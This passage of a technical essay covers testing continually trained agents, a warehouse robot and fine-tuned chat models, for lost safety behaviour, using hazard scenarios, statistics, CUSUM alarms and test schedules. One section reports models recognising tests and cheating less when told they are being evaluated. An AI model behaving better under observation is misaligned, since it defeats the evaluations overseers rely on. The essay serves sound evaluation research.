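The operator can test the agent on exact copies of encounters from task A, on new variants of them, or on the old hazard in the agent's current workplace. Exact copies are a partial exception to the rule against training on test scenarios, because the agent trained on them in task A, but they must stay out of all later training.

| Scenario | Example | What a failure suggests if the old checkpoint passed | What a pass leaves open |
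|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same person on the same route as in task A | The agent has lost a response it once had | It may remember only these cases |
| New variant | A taller person on a different route | The agent's caution has become narrower or weaker | Other variants may still fail |
| Hazard inside the new task | A person in the closed section of task B | The agent's caution doesn't cover its present work | It may have lost its caution in the old aisles |

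The comparison with the old checkpoint matters most for variants, because an agent can't forget a response it never had. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by counting losses only among the items that a model answered correctly before the update. Suppose the old robot passes 150 of 200 variants and the current one passes 120. The pass rate has dropped by 15 percentage points, but if 15 of those 120 are variants that the old robot failed, the current robot has lost 45 of the original 150 safe responses, or 30%.

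Some of that 30% may be chance, since a robot that acts partly at random can pass a scenario once and fail it the next time. Running the old checkpoint twice gives a baseline. If it fails 10% of the 150 scenarios on the second run, only the remaining 20 points are evidence of change. Kaplan uses a similar check, asking the same model every question twice to measure how much its score varies between runs.

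Tests with hazards inside the new task are the most relevant to an operator who fears that someone will wander into a closed section, but their results are the hardest to interpret. The old checkpoint never learned task B, so it may drive badly there or pass only because it moves so slowly. If the current robot fails, it may have forgotten its caution, or its caution may never have extended to that kind of aisle. If it passes the copies and variants but fails in the closed section, the second explanation becomes more likely. A robot that learned task B with people present is a better comparison than the old checkpoint, because it shows what a robot with the same skills can do.

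Researchers could test Coursey and colleagues' robot arm this way by keeping the mug out of reach while the arm trains on a later task and putting the mug back only for the trials.

### Pass-or-fail scores and graded scores

The simplest score is the share of trials in which the agent breaks the constraint. It measures what the operator cares about, but small changes take many trials to detect. If the robot's chance of failing to slow rises from 1% to 5%, it will still pass ten trials in a row 60% of the time, compared with 90% before.

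A graded score can register the change sooner. If the policy is a network that outputs probabilities, the operator can read the probability of the unsafe action directly in each scenario. Small probabilities are easier to compare as log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)):

| Moment | Conditional violation probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| End of A | 1% | −4.6 |
| End of B | 5% | −2.9 |
| End of C | 20% | −1.4 |
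| End of D | 60% | +0.4 |

The log-odds rose by a similar amount in each task, between 1.5 and 1.8, so task B eroded the constraint about as much as the other tasks did, even though the probability rose only a little in task B and rose most in task D. Log-odds are a suitable scale for networks because training acts on them directly. In the one-neuron robot, the log-odds of slowing down are exactly w·x, the score that each update raises or lowers.

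The advantage comes from reading the network's probabilities directly. Converting a failure rate counted from ten trials to log-odds adds no information.

Log-odds can also raise false alarms. In Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent, the probability of a catastrophic action sometimes fell to 10⁻⁹. A rise from there to 10⁻⁵ adds 9.2 to the log-odds, more than five times as much as a rise from 1% to 5%, but the agent is still very unlikely to act dangerously. An operator should therefore also check the probability itself and whether a rise persists over several checkpoints.

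When actions are continuous, such as steering or braking, the operator can measure the distance to the boundary instead. Suppose the robot must slow down at least 2 metres before it reaches a person. If it used to slow at 3.5 metres and now slows at 2.3, it still passes every trial, but its margin has shrunk from 1.5 metres to 0.3. A few close calls may barely change the average margin, so the operator should record the smallest margin too.

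Graded scores don't help when nearly every answer already gets the top score. Kaplan had a second model rate answers from 1 (clearly misaligned) to 7 (clearly aligned). When the tested model reasoned before answering, 97% of its answers scored 7 after fine-tuning on correct advice alone, and fine-tuning on data that was 75% harmful changed the average rating by only 0.02. With reasoning switched off, the same harmful fine-tuning lowered the average rating by 1.74 and the share of acceptable answers by 30 percentage points. An operator should therefore test an agent in every configuration it may run in, including any with less reasoning or without a safety filter.

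A pass-or-fail score can also make a loss look more complete than it is. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) wrote facts into a model one after another, then examined earlier facts that the model could no longer answer questions about. The median statement of such a fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model first learned it. A hazard response that fails every trial might likewise be partly intact, which would matter for repairing it but would not make the failures less dangerous.

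### Searching for failures outside the list

An operator's list of scenarios will always be incomplete, and random trials may not fill the gaps. Uesato and colleagues showed that random trials can be misleading when failures are rare. After 300,000 training episodes, one of their humanoids fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing one fall, a tester who chose starting positions at random would have needed more episodes than the humanoid was trained on.

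Their 2018 method used the mistakes of weaker agents to find those of stronger ones. Earlier in training, the same agent had failed much more often, and the records of those failures already existed. The method has three steps:

1. Train a network on the old records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.
2. Draw many possible starting conditions and pick the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
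3. Run the current agent from there, and repeat with new draws until it fails.

They tried this on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car that had to avoid hitting walls. The figures below are medians over five agents.

| | Episodes to find a failure, random trials | Episodes to find a failure, guided search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

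For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 humanoid policies saved during training. After 500,000 random trials, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the tester could not rank them. Guided trials quickly exposed the weak ones, and the policy chosen using guided trials was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random trials.

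A search concentrates on difficult cases, so its raw failure rate is much too high. The remedy is the importance weighting used for old episodes, applied this time to the starting conditions. If the tester tries dark corners ten times as often as the robot would meet them, each failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. Uesato and colleagues prove that the most precise estimate comes from choosing each starting condition in proportion to

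how often it normally occurs × √(its chance of causing a failure)

The square root keeps some trials in places that look safe. This matters because the predictor may be wrong about them.

Uesato and colleagues' agents learned a single task, so their results don't show how well the method finds forgotten behaviour. The method assumes that the current agent fails in ways related to earlier failures. A robot that is losing its caution may return to its old mistakes, for which records from early in task A are a good guide, but it may also make new ones. For example, early in task A it might have missed people in dark corners, while after three tasks that reward speed it might miss them on long straight aisles. An operator could add records from robots deliberately trained without people until they forgot their caution. The search must also draw its starting conditions from task A or the list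 of hazards, because conditions drawn from task D will never put a person in front of the robot.

Another way to search is to look for inputs on which the current model behaves differently from its old checkpoint. *Adversarial Latent Embedding Repair for LLM Continual Learning* (Xia, Tong and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents such a method for language models, which turn each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method adjusts these embeddings directly, rather than the text, to find the few that make the updated model's output scores differ most from those of a frozen reference copy. It then trains the updated model to match the reference on those inputs. The paper reports a better balance between learning and retention on two fine-tuning datasets and six general-purpose benchmarks, but these results are not evidence about hazards.

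*CFA* (2026) also compares a model's outputs with those of a frozen copy, because in its experiments forgetting tracked changes in behaviour rather than how far the weights had moved. It uses a fixed set of inputs and describes choosing them as the harder question.

The largest difference may not be the most dangerous one. In the one-neuron robot, the chance of slowing fell by 0.83 in an empty aisle and by 0.71 for a person. A search for the biggest change in probability would return the empty aisle, where the change was intended. A search that compared scores before the sigmoid would find a tie, because both fell by 5. Someone has to decide which changes are harmful or restrict the search to states where the unsafe action would cause harm. Xia and colleagues' method may also find an embedding that matches no text a user could write.

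A search can't find a hazard that its simulator can't produce. If nobody has thought of spilled oil, the simulated warehouse has dry floors in every trial. An operator can roughly estimate how well the tests catch unforeseen hazards by deliberately leaving out a known one. For example, one team builds the scenarios and the search without considering forklifts, and another checks whether the tests would have exposed a robot that ignores forklifts. If they wouldn't, the operator has little reason to trust the tests to catch unknown hazards. If they would, that is weaker evidence that the tests can be trusted, because unknown hazards may resemble the known ones less than forklifts resemble people.

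### Agents that recognise a test

A hazard test is misleading if the agent behaves better in tests than in real use. Language models can often tell the two apart. Researchers usually measure this by showing a model records of both and calculating the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real case. Guessing gives 0.5. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 across nine leading models, and up to 0.95 for records of agents at work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found scores between 0.76 and 0.89 for 12 models, and the newest model from each of three companies scored highest in its family. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from recognizing almost no tests to nearly matching US models within months.

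Counting a model's spontaneous mentions of being tested underestimates how often it recognizes a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

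Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes one study in which stated awareness had little effect on open-weight reasoning models and another in which it made a model refuse more often. Kaplan's questions were rated 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests, but the most test-like ones showed no less change than the others.

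Some newer models seem more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Claude models one task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls the work tentative. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) draws on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, internal readings linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, the report gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

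Recognising tests could make an agent's forgetting look much less severe than it is. Suppose an agent now breaks an old constraint in 60% of the scenarios it thinks are real, but in only 5% of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 80% of the test scenarios, its measured rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%. Comparing it with an old checkpoint doesn't solve the problem, because the training that eroded its caution may also have made it better at spotting tests. An operator can run each scenario with and without an explicit statement that it is a test, as peralice did. A large difference means that the score depends on whether the agent thinks it is being tested, but a small one doesn't rule this out, because the agent may have recognised the test both times. Placing the hazard in the middle of an ordinary job gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested.

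A simple robot can show the same pattern without any concept of a test. If it has met people only in a simulator, its network may have learned to slow down only when it detects features of simulated people, such as missing shadows. It would then pass every simulated trial but fail to slow down for real people. Feeding the network real camera images of people, alongside simulated versions of the same scenes, would expose the difference without putting anyone in front of the robot.

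## How often to test and how many trials are enough

A held-back hazard test can miss a lost constraint if the operator runs it at the wrong moment or with too few trials. Most studies of continual learning test at the end of each task, but an agent may behave worst at some other time.

### The dip after a task change

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested image classifiers on their earlier tasks after every update. The classifiers learned groups of images in sequence, and each training batch mixed new examples with stored old ones. Soon after a new task began, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell steeply, then partly or fully recovered. De Lange and colleagues call this the stability gap. Tests at the end of each task had missed the drop because much of the recovery had happened by then.

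Their main measure is minimum accuracy. For each earlier task, they take the lowest accuracy at any time since the classifier finished learning it, and then average over the tasks. The result depends on how often they test:

| Images | Every update | Every 10 updates | Every 100 | Every 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.0% | 77.4% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
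| Larger photographs (MiniImagenet) | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| Pictures in four styles (DomainNet) | 9.6% | 11.0% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The clearest example of infrequent testing hiding a drop is on the digits, where testing every 100 updates would have put the worst accuracy at 91% when it was really 73%. On the photographs, accuracy fell so far that even infrequent tests found very low values, though this was partly luck. In two of the five CIFAR10 runs, tests every 100 updates missed a drop to zero on one task.

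De Lange and colleagues also define windowed forgetting, the largest fall in accuracy within a fixed number of consecutive tests. It needs no task boundaries, so it suits an agent whose tasks blend into each other. For a hazard test, the equivalent is the largest rise in the conditional violation probability within the window.

Worst-case measures exaggerate the drop in performance when each test is small, because they record only the unluckiest result. On the digits, De Lange and colleagues found that the largest fall within 100 updates was 20.8 percentage points with the full test set, but 27.8 points with only 100 images per task.

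They attribute the dip to the gradients. When a task ends, the network already fits its old examples, so those examples produce almost no gradient. The first updates on the new task therefore depend almost entirely on the new examples, and they damage the old behaviour. The old examples then produce larger gradients, and the network relearns the old behaviour. EWC has the same weakness because its pull on each weight grows with the weight's distance from its old value, so the pull is zero at the first update and weak for the next few.

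The recovery thus depends on having old examples to relearn from. An agent that replays encounters with the hazard might lose its caution briefly and then regain it. The warehouse robot has no people in its new data, so on this account it would lose its caution and not regain it.

### The same dip in reinforcement learning

*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) reports the dip in agents that choose actions. The agents learned to balance a pole on a cart in three successive tasks. The tasks had the same physics and rewards but differed in how they scrambled the four numbers that describe the cart and pole. A label told the agent which task it was in. The dip appeared even though the agents kept practising every earlier task alongside the new one, in equal shares.

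Pusch and colleagues ran four algorithms with 50 random seeds each. During the first 30,000 steps of each task, they tested every 15 steps and averaged the reward over 15 episodes. All four algorithms lost a large part of their reward on an earlier task after at least one task change, then recovered partly or fully. The dip also appeared when the experimenters kept the replay buffers and optimizer state across task changes.

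They also tested policies whose weights lay on a straight line between the checkpoints from the ends of successive tasks. For two of the algorithms, these policies earned almost as much reward on the first task as the checkpoints did, although the agent's performance on that task had dipped sharply during the training between them. An agent can therefore perform badly partway through training on a task even if the checkpoints at both ends, and every blend of their weights, perform well.

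These tests used small simulated tasks and measured reward, not cost. Nobody has yet shown a stability gap in a safety constraint, but an agent that works while it learns could meet a hazard during one. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) makes the same point about systems that people use before training has settled.

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a much smaller dip when new examples enter training gradually, starting from a weight of zero, so an abrupt switch calls for more frequent testing than a gradual one. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared tasks of 50, 200 and 400 generations. Averaged over methods, longer tasks caused more forgetting in every environment, and an operator who tests only just after the switch would miss that slower loss.

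Skills can also appear and disappear between checkpoints. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tracked language models through further training. Depending on the model and benchmark, the models answered between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end. Chance inflates these figures, because a model that gets a question right half the time will probably get it right at one of several checkpoints and may still fail at the last.

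Pusch and colleagues ran one test episode per earlier task for every step of training. That is practical for a simulated pole but not for a physical robot tested with a dummy in the aisle, so an operator has to decide how few trials are enough.

### What a clean result establishes

Suppose the agent breaks the constraint with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no violations in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

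upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) traces it to papers from the early 1980s. After 10 clean trials, the rule gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%. After 50, the rule gives 6% and the exact bound is 5.8%. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30 and warns that seeing no harmful events doesn't prove that a treatment causes none.

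The number of trials depends on what the operator wants to establish. The warehouse robot's cost limit is 0.01 per episode and people appear in 10% of episodes, so the robot meets the limit if it fails to slow for no more than 10% of people. The operator needs 29 trials without a failure to support that with 95% confidence. Supporting, at the same confidence, that the robot's failure rate is still no higher than its original 1% requires 299.

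The same formula gives the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. The last column shows how often a robot that has forgotten nothing but still fails 1% of the time would also produce at least one.

| Violation rate to detect | Trials needed | Chance of a violation from a healthy robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 5% | 59 | 45% |
| 20% | 14 | 13% |
| 60% | 4 | 4% |

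If the operator treats any violation in 59 trials as a sign of forgetting, a healthy robot will trigger the alarm almost half the time. Allowing a few violations reduces false alarms but requires more trials. With 181 trials and an alarm at five or more violations, the operator still detects a 5% violation rate 95% of the time, and the false-alarm rate falls to 3.6%.

Once violations occur, the rule of three no longer applies. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which works for any number of failures. Its method is for buyers who can query a policy but can't inspect it. Showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 45 episodes with no failures, or 77 with one. *CORE-RL* avoids the normal approximation because that approximation is unreliable near zero, where a safe agent's failure rate should be. It also counts an episode as a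 failure if the agent doesn't complete its task, so an agent can't pass by doing nothing.

These numbers all require independent trials. GS and colleagues draw a fresh starting state and fresh noise for each episode. If a robot always takes its most probable action in a deterministic simulator, running one scenario 59 times gives the same result 59 times and counts as one trial. Running 59 scenarios that differ only in the colour of a jacket gives little more evidence than one trial.

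### How far a clean result should change an operator's mind

The bound doesn't use anything the operator already believes about the robot. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works with odds instead. A clean result multiplies the odds that the agent is unsafe by

((1 − unsafe rate) ÷ (1 − safe rate))ⁿ

After 59 trials without a failure, the odds that the robot's failure rate is 5% rather than 1% are 0.088 times what they were before. An operator who started with even odds should now put the chance of the 5% rate at about 8%.

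Clean results are much less informative when violations are rare or the two rates being compared are close. Kaur calculates that for harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds in favor of the higher rate, and 458 cut them tenfold. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts reduce those odds by only about 23%.

Choosing better scenarios can help more than running more trials. In Kaur's illustration, an attempt to elicit harm would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that produce no harm, given harm rates of 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for safe ones. An attempt that succeeds equally often on safe and unsafe models can't distinguish them, however high its success rate. For the warehouse, the best scenarios are ones that the old checkpoint almost always passes and a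 robot without caution usually fails. An operator can look for them by training a spare copy of the robot with no people around until it forgets its caution. As with a guided search, the operator must reweight the failures before estimating expected cost.

### Adding up evidence across checkpoints

The more often a robot is tested, the more likely a false alarm becomes. A test with a false-alarm rate of 3.6% will raise at least one alarm in 20 checkpoints about half the time, even if the robot never changes. Treating each test separately also ignores evidence that builds up across checkpoints, since two violations at each of three successive checkpoints are more worrying than two at a single checkpoint.

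The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954, deals with both problems. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard form, which starts at zero and updates after every trial:

new sum = max(0, old sum + ln(chance of this result after the loss ÷ chance of this result before it))

The alarm sounds when the sum reaches a threshold. If the violation rate is 1% when the agent is healthy and 5% after the loss, each violation adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61 to the sum and each pass adds ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.04, so about 39 passes cancel one violation.

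With a threshold of 3, two violations trigger an alarm if at most five passes come between them, and three violations can trigger one when they are farther apart. The table gives the average number of trials before an alarm, starting from zero.

| True violation rate | Alarm at the first violation | CUSUM with a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (healthy) | 100 | about 1,130 |
| 5% | 20 | 63 |
| 20% | 5 | 11 |
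| 60% | 1.7 | 3.3 |

With 20 trials at each checkpoint, a healthy robot causes a false alarm about once in 56 checkpoints. A rise to 5% takes three or four checkpoints to detect on average, and a rise to 20% usually takes one. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer and detection slower. According to *SafeDream* (2026), which cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides, no other method detects a change sooner for the same rate of false alarms. That holds when the rates before and after the change are known, but an operator usually has to guess the rate after it.

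The reset at zero keeps a long run of clean trials from delaying the detection of later violations. Without it, 1,000 clean trials would put the sum at −41, and the robot would have to commit about 28 violations in a row before the sum rose above 3. The signed sum of violations in the operating record has this flaw.

Running the same scenarios at every checkpoint can cause a false alarm. If the healthy robot always fails one of them, that scenario adds 1.61 each time and eventually triggers the alarm by itself. The operator can find such scenarios by running the old checkpoint twice, and then either remove them or draw new scenarios for each test.

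CUSUM also works with graded scores. *SafeDream* uses it to detect attempts to manipulate a chatbot over several turns. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds up the differences. An operator could do the same with the log-odds that the agent takes the unsafe action in stored hazard states.

### The proof-test rule

Engineers have long had to look after protections that stand idle. An emergency valve may stay open for years, and if it sticks, nobody notices until someone tests it or an emergency requires it to close. A scheduled test of such a device is called a proof test. If the device fails at a constant rate r and someone tests it every T years, the average chance that it has failed when an emergency comes is about

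r × T ÷ 2

Lundteigen and Rausand derive the rule in a set of university slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by averaging over the time between tests. The chance that the device has failed is zero just after a successful test and rises to about rT just before the next one, so the average is about rT/2. The rule assumes that each test and repair leaves the device as good as new.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, describes an illustrative valve that fails at a rate of 0.016 per year and is tested every four years. Its average chance of failing when needed is 0.016 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.032. Moving the valve slightly every three months would reveal the faults that account for 0.009 of the 0.016, reducing that chance to 0.015. Even an hourly partial test could not reduce it below 0.014, because the other faults could still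 go undetected for up to four years, until the full test. In the warehouse, an operator who tests hourly with people on foot but never with people on scooters could likewise miss failures that occur only around scooters.

Suppose records from many similar robots show that 4% of them lose their caution during a task of 10,000 episodes. With one test per task, the rule gives an average chance of 2% that a robot has lost its caution when someone unexpectedly walks in. With ten evenly spaced tests, the chance is 0.2%.

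This estimate fails if the losses cluster at task changes, as the stability gap suggests they might. If every loss happens in the first 100 episodes and the only test is at the end of the task, a robot that loses its caution works without it for almost the whole task, and the average is close to 4%, not 2%. Ten evenly spaced tests reduce the average to about 0.4%. A single test at episode 100 does better than all ten, reducing it to below 0.04%.

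An agent's caution can fade gradually, whereas a valve either closes or sticks, so the operator has to average the conditional violation probability over the period between tests instead of the chance of complete failure. Tests can also miss faults, which the rule assumes never happens. A robot that fails to slow for 5% of people will pass 14 trials in a row 49% of the time. Retraining may not leave an agent as good as new either, since the next task may erode the same behaviour faster than before.

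The failure rate is also hard to estimate. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a component that passes about 56 yearly tests before one reveals a fault. With 25 such components, a fault turns up about every other year. Testing 25 robots that run copies of one policy wouldn't reveal a fault sooner, because they would all forget at once. Such shared causes can account for most of the risk even when they are uncommon. In another of their examples, a system works as long as two of its three components do. Shared causes account for a tenth of each component's failures but about 87% of the chance that the whole system fails.

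HSE adds that real emergencies should be much rarer than tests, so that a test finds the fault first. If someone wanders into a closed section once in 50,000 episodes, testing every 1,000 episodes is frequent enough. When people return to the aisles and the robot meets one every ten episodes, no practical testing schedule is frequent enough, so the operator has to test before letting people back in.

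### Changes in options that nobody tries

Multi-armed bandit problems provide a more general argument for forcing tests. In these problems, a player repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, or arms, whose average payouts are unknown. A good player soon finds the best arm and rarely tries the others. In a switching bandit, the payouts can change without notice, including those of arms the player isn't using.

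*Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2025) describes a simple case in which the player's favourite arm keeps paying the same while another arm becomes better. The player can't detect this change by playing only the favourite, however long they continue. The warehouse log is limited in the same way.

Garivier and Moulines (2008, final version 2011) proved in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that if a player doesn't try every arm often enough, there is always some change that the player will miss for a long time. Their result applies to UCB, a standard strategy that plays the arm with the highest plausible payout. When payouts are stable, UCB tries an inferior arm only about log T times in T rounds. When payouts can change, its expected loss can be as large as a constant times T/log T, which is almost as bad as losing a fixed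 amount every round.

In a 10,000-round simulation from the same paper, one arm paid out 50% of the time throughout, while another arm's payout rate rose from 40% to 90% at round 3,000 and fell back at round 5,000. UCB detected the rise quickly because its estimate for that arm was still uncertain, but it took a very long time to return to the steady arm after the fall. Two versions of UCB that discount or discard old observations adapted much faster.

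Later methods add a change detector and make the player try neglected arms. CuSum-UCB, for example, combines UCB with a CUSUM test. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) shows how to pair almost any good strategy with a suitable detector. In this method, the player tries every arm once at regular intervals, whatever the strategy recommends. Without these forced trials, even an excellent detector would take far too long to get enough data on the neglected arms.

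Trying every arm more often costs more but shortens the delay before the player notices a change. Huang and colleagues find that the best rate grows with the square root of the number of changes, so four times as many changes call for twice as many forced trials. Hazard tests follow a similar rule. Suppose each test costs c, and an agent that has lost its caution causes an expected harm of H per episode. Using the proof-test rule, the total cost per episode is c/T + H × rT/2, which is lowest when

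T = √(2c ÷ (rH))

If losses become four times as frequent, the operator should test twice as often.

The bandit literature also shows why an operator should check that a detector works in practice. Huang and colleagues report that the detection test in MASTER, a method with strong theoretical guarantees, never triggers in realistic problems of fewer than 143 billion rounds.

Latent forgetting differs from a bandit problem in that the agent changes rather than the world, though in both cases only a trial can reveal the change. A bandit player also has to use a real turn for each trial, whereas a warehouse operator can often use a simulator.

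### Fixed schedules and tests after updates

An operator can test at fixed times or whenever the model changes. If the robot's weights stay frozen between monthly updates, weekly tests mostly examine an unchanged policy, and a test just after each update would find a loss sooner. *SafeAnchor* (2026) tests after each update as a language model learns one specialist field after another, using 200 held-back harmful prompts. If the model's refusal rate has fallen too far below its original value, a short round of safety training follows. This training was triggered three times in 15 updates. With 200 prompts and a refusal rate near 90%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a threshold set very close to the original rate would often trigger retraining by chance.

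*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that passing a behavioural test does not guarantee safety after one more update, so an agent that passed before an update still needs testing after it.

An agent that learns continuously updates at every step, so running a full test after each update would be impractical. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) suggests a compromise, with forced trials that are frequent after each detected change and become rarer until the next one. In the warehouse, the operator usually knows when a task changes and could test after 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 episodes. That takes nine tests, one fewer than testing every 1,000 episodes would, and six of them fall within the first 300 episodes, when a sudden loss is most likely. During the long gaps later in the task, the operator could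 take quick readings from stored hazard states and run a full test whenever those readings change.

Fixed schedules are still useful for catching changes outside the model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such changes for deployed systems, including new users, new tools and new documents for the model to consult. A warehouse robot with a frozen model can also start failing because its camera lens gets dirty. No update would prompt a test in that case, and a test that feeds stored images straight into the network would miss the fault, so the periodic test has to use the camera.

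## Language models tested after training that contains no hazards

Researchers who study language models routinely leave a hazard out of later training and then test for it, which robotics researchers rarely do. Developers train a chat model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for malicious code. They or their customers then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a narrower set of examples, such as mathematics problems. If those examples include no harmful requests, the model never has to refuse anything during fine-tuning. Its mathematics score may rise while its tendency to refuse weakens, and only a separate test with harmful requests reveals the loss.

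Here the hazard is a harmful request, and a model breaks the constraint by helping with it. Researchers in this field call the conditional violation probability the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests in a test set that get an unsafe answer.

### Cheap tests and what they leave out

Much of the evidence on lost safety behaviour comes from language models because they are easy to test. A harmful request is a line of text, whereas testing how a warehouse robot responds to a person in front of it takes a simulator or a dummy. The request presents the hazard immediately, so testers don't have to choose a starting position, and they can use a second model to grade hundreds of answers.

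The attack success rate is only a rough measure of harm. It usually counts minor and grave harms equally, and it doesn't measure how often real users make such requests. The refusal rate is even rougher. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent before and after it stored lessons from its earlier work. Its refusal rate for risky code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, but its attack success rate rose only from 0.6% to 20.6%. About a quarter of its later answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks, so counting only successful attacks would have missed more than half of the lost refusals.

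Hazards for agents that use tools are harder to stage. A phishing site is dangerous only to an agent that can click on it, so the tester has to build a working browser, a set of web pages and a way to detect what the agent does. Agent-SafetyBench, a test collection for such agents, uses 349 environments for its 2,000 cases.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), work from that period showed that training on ten adversarial examples could compromise a model's safety, and that even training on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary instruction datasets, unintentionally weakened it.

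Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated this as a continual-learning problem with two tasks. For the first, safety, they trained each model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked alarming. The second was a task a customer might choose: solving school mathematics problems, judging whether film reviews were positive, or writing Python code. They then measured the average attack success rate across three sets of harmful prompts.

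They compared ordinary fine-tuning with six methods from continual learning. The table gives attack success rates for LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, after fine-tuning on data with no harmful content.

| Method | Uses stored harmful prompts while fine-tuning | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| EWC | No | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
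| MagMax | No | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Learning without forgetting | No | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Dark experience replay | Yes | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh learning | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Training on 5,000 mathematics examples caused ten times as much forgetting of safety constraints as training on 5,000 film reviews, although neither set contained anything harmful. One possible reason is that film reviews require only a short label, while mathematics and code train the model to give long, helpful answers. An operator could not have predicted the difference by checking the data for harmful content.

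The three methods that stored harmful prompts kept the attack success rate below 2%. One of them, dark experience replay, also stores the old model's output scores for those prompts and trains the new model to reproduce them. Comparing these methods with ordinary fine-tuning is much like comparing a robot that keeps meeting people with one that doesn't, except that each stored prompt comes with the right answer.

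Learning without forgetting did almost as well with no harmful prompts. It penalises changes in the model's internal response to the new data, which presumably limits how far training can alter weights that refusal also depends on. But when Alssum and colleagues made 20% of the mathematics data harmful, the attack success rate under this method rose to 55.6%.

A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing too many requests, including harmless ones. Alssum and colleagues checked for this in runs with 10% harmful data. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model trained with dark experience replay refused 14.4% of harmless questions that looked alarming, compared with 3.0% for learning without forgetting and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. A safety test for a language model therefore needs to include harmless questions as well as harmful ones.

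### A hundred ordinary examples

Much less training can be enough. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca. They used each model as released and in two versions with extra safety training. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after training all the weights.

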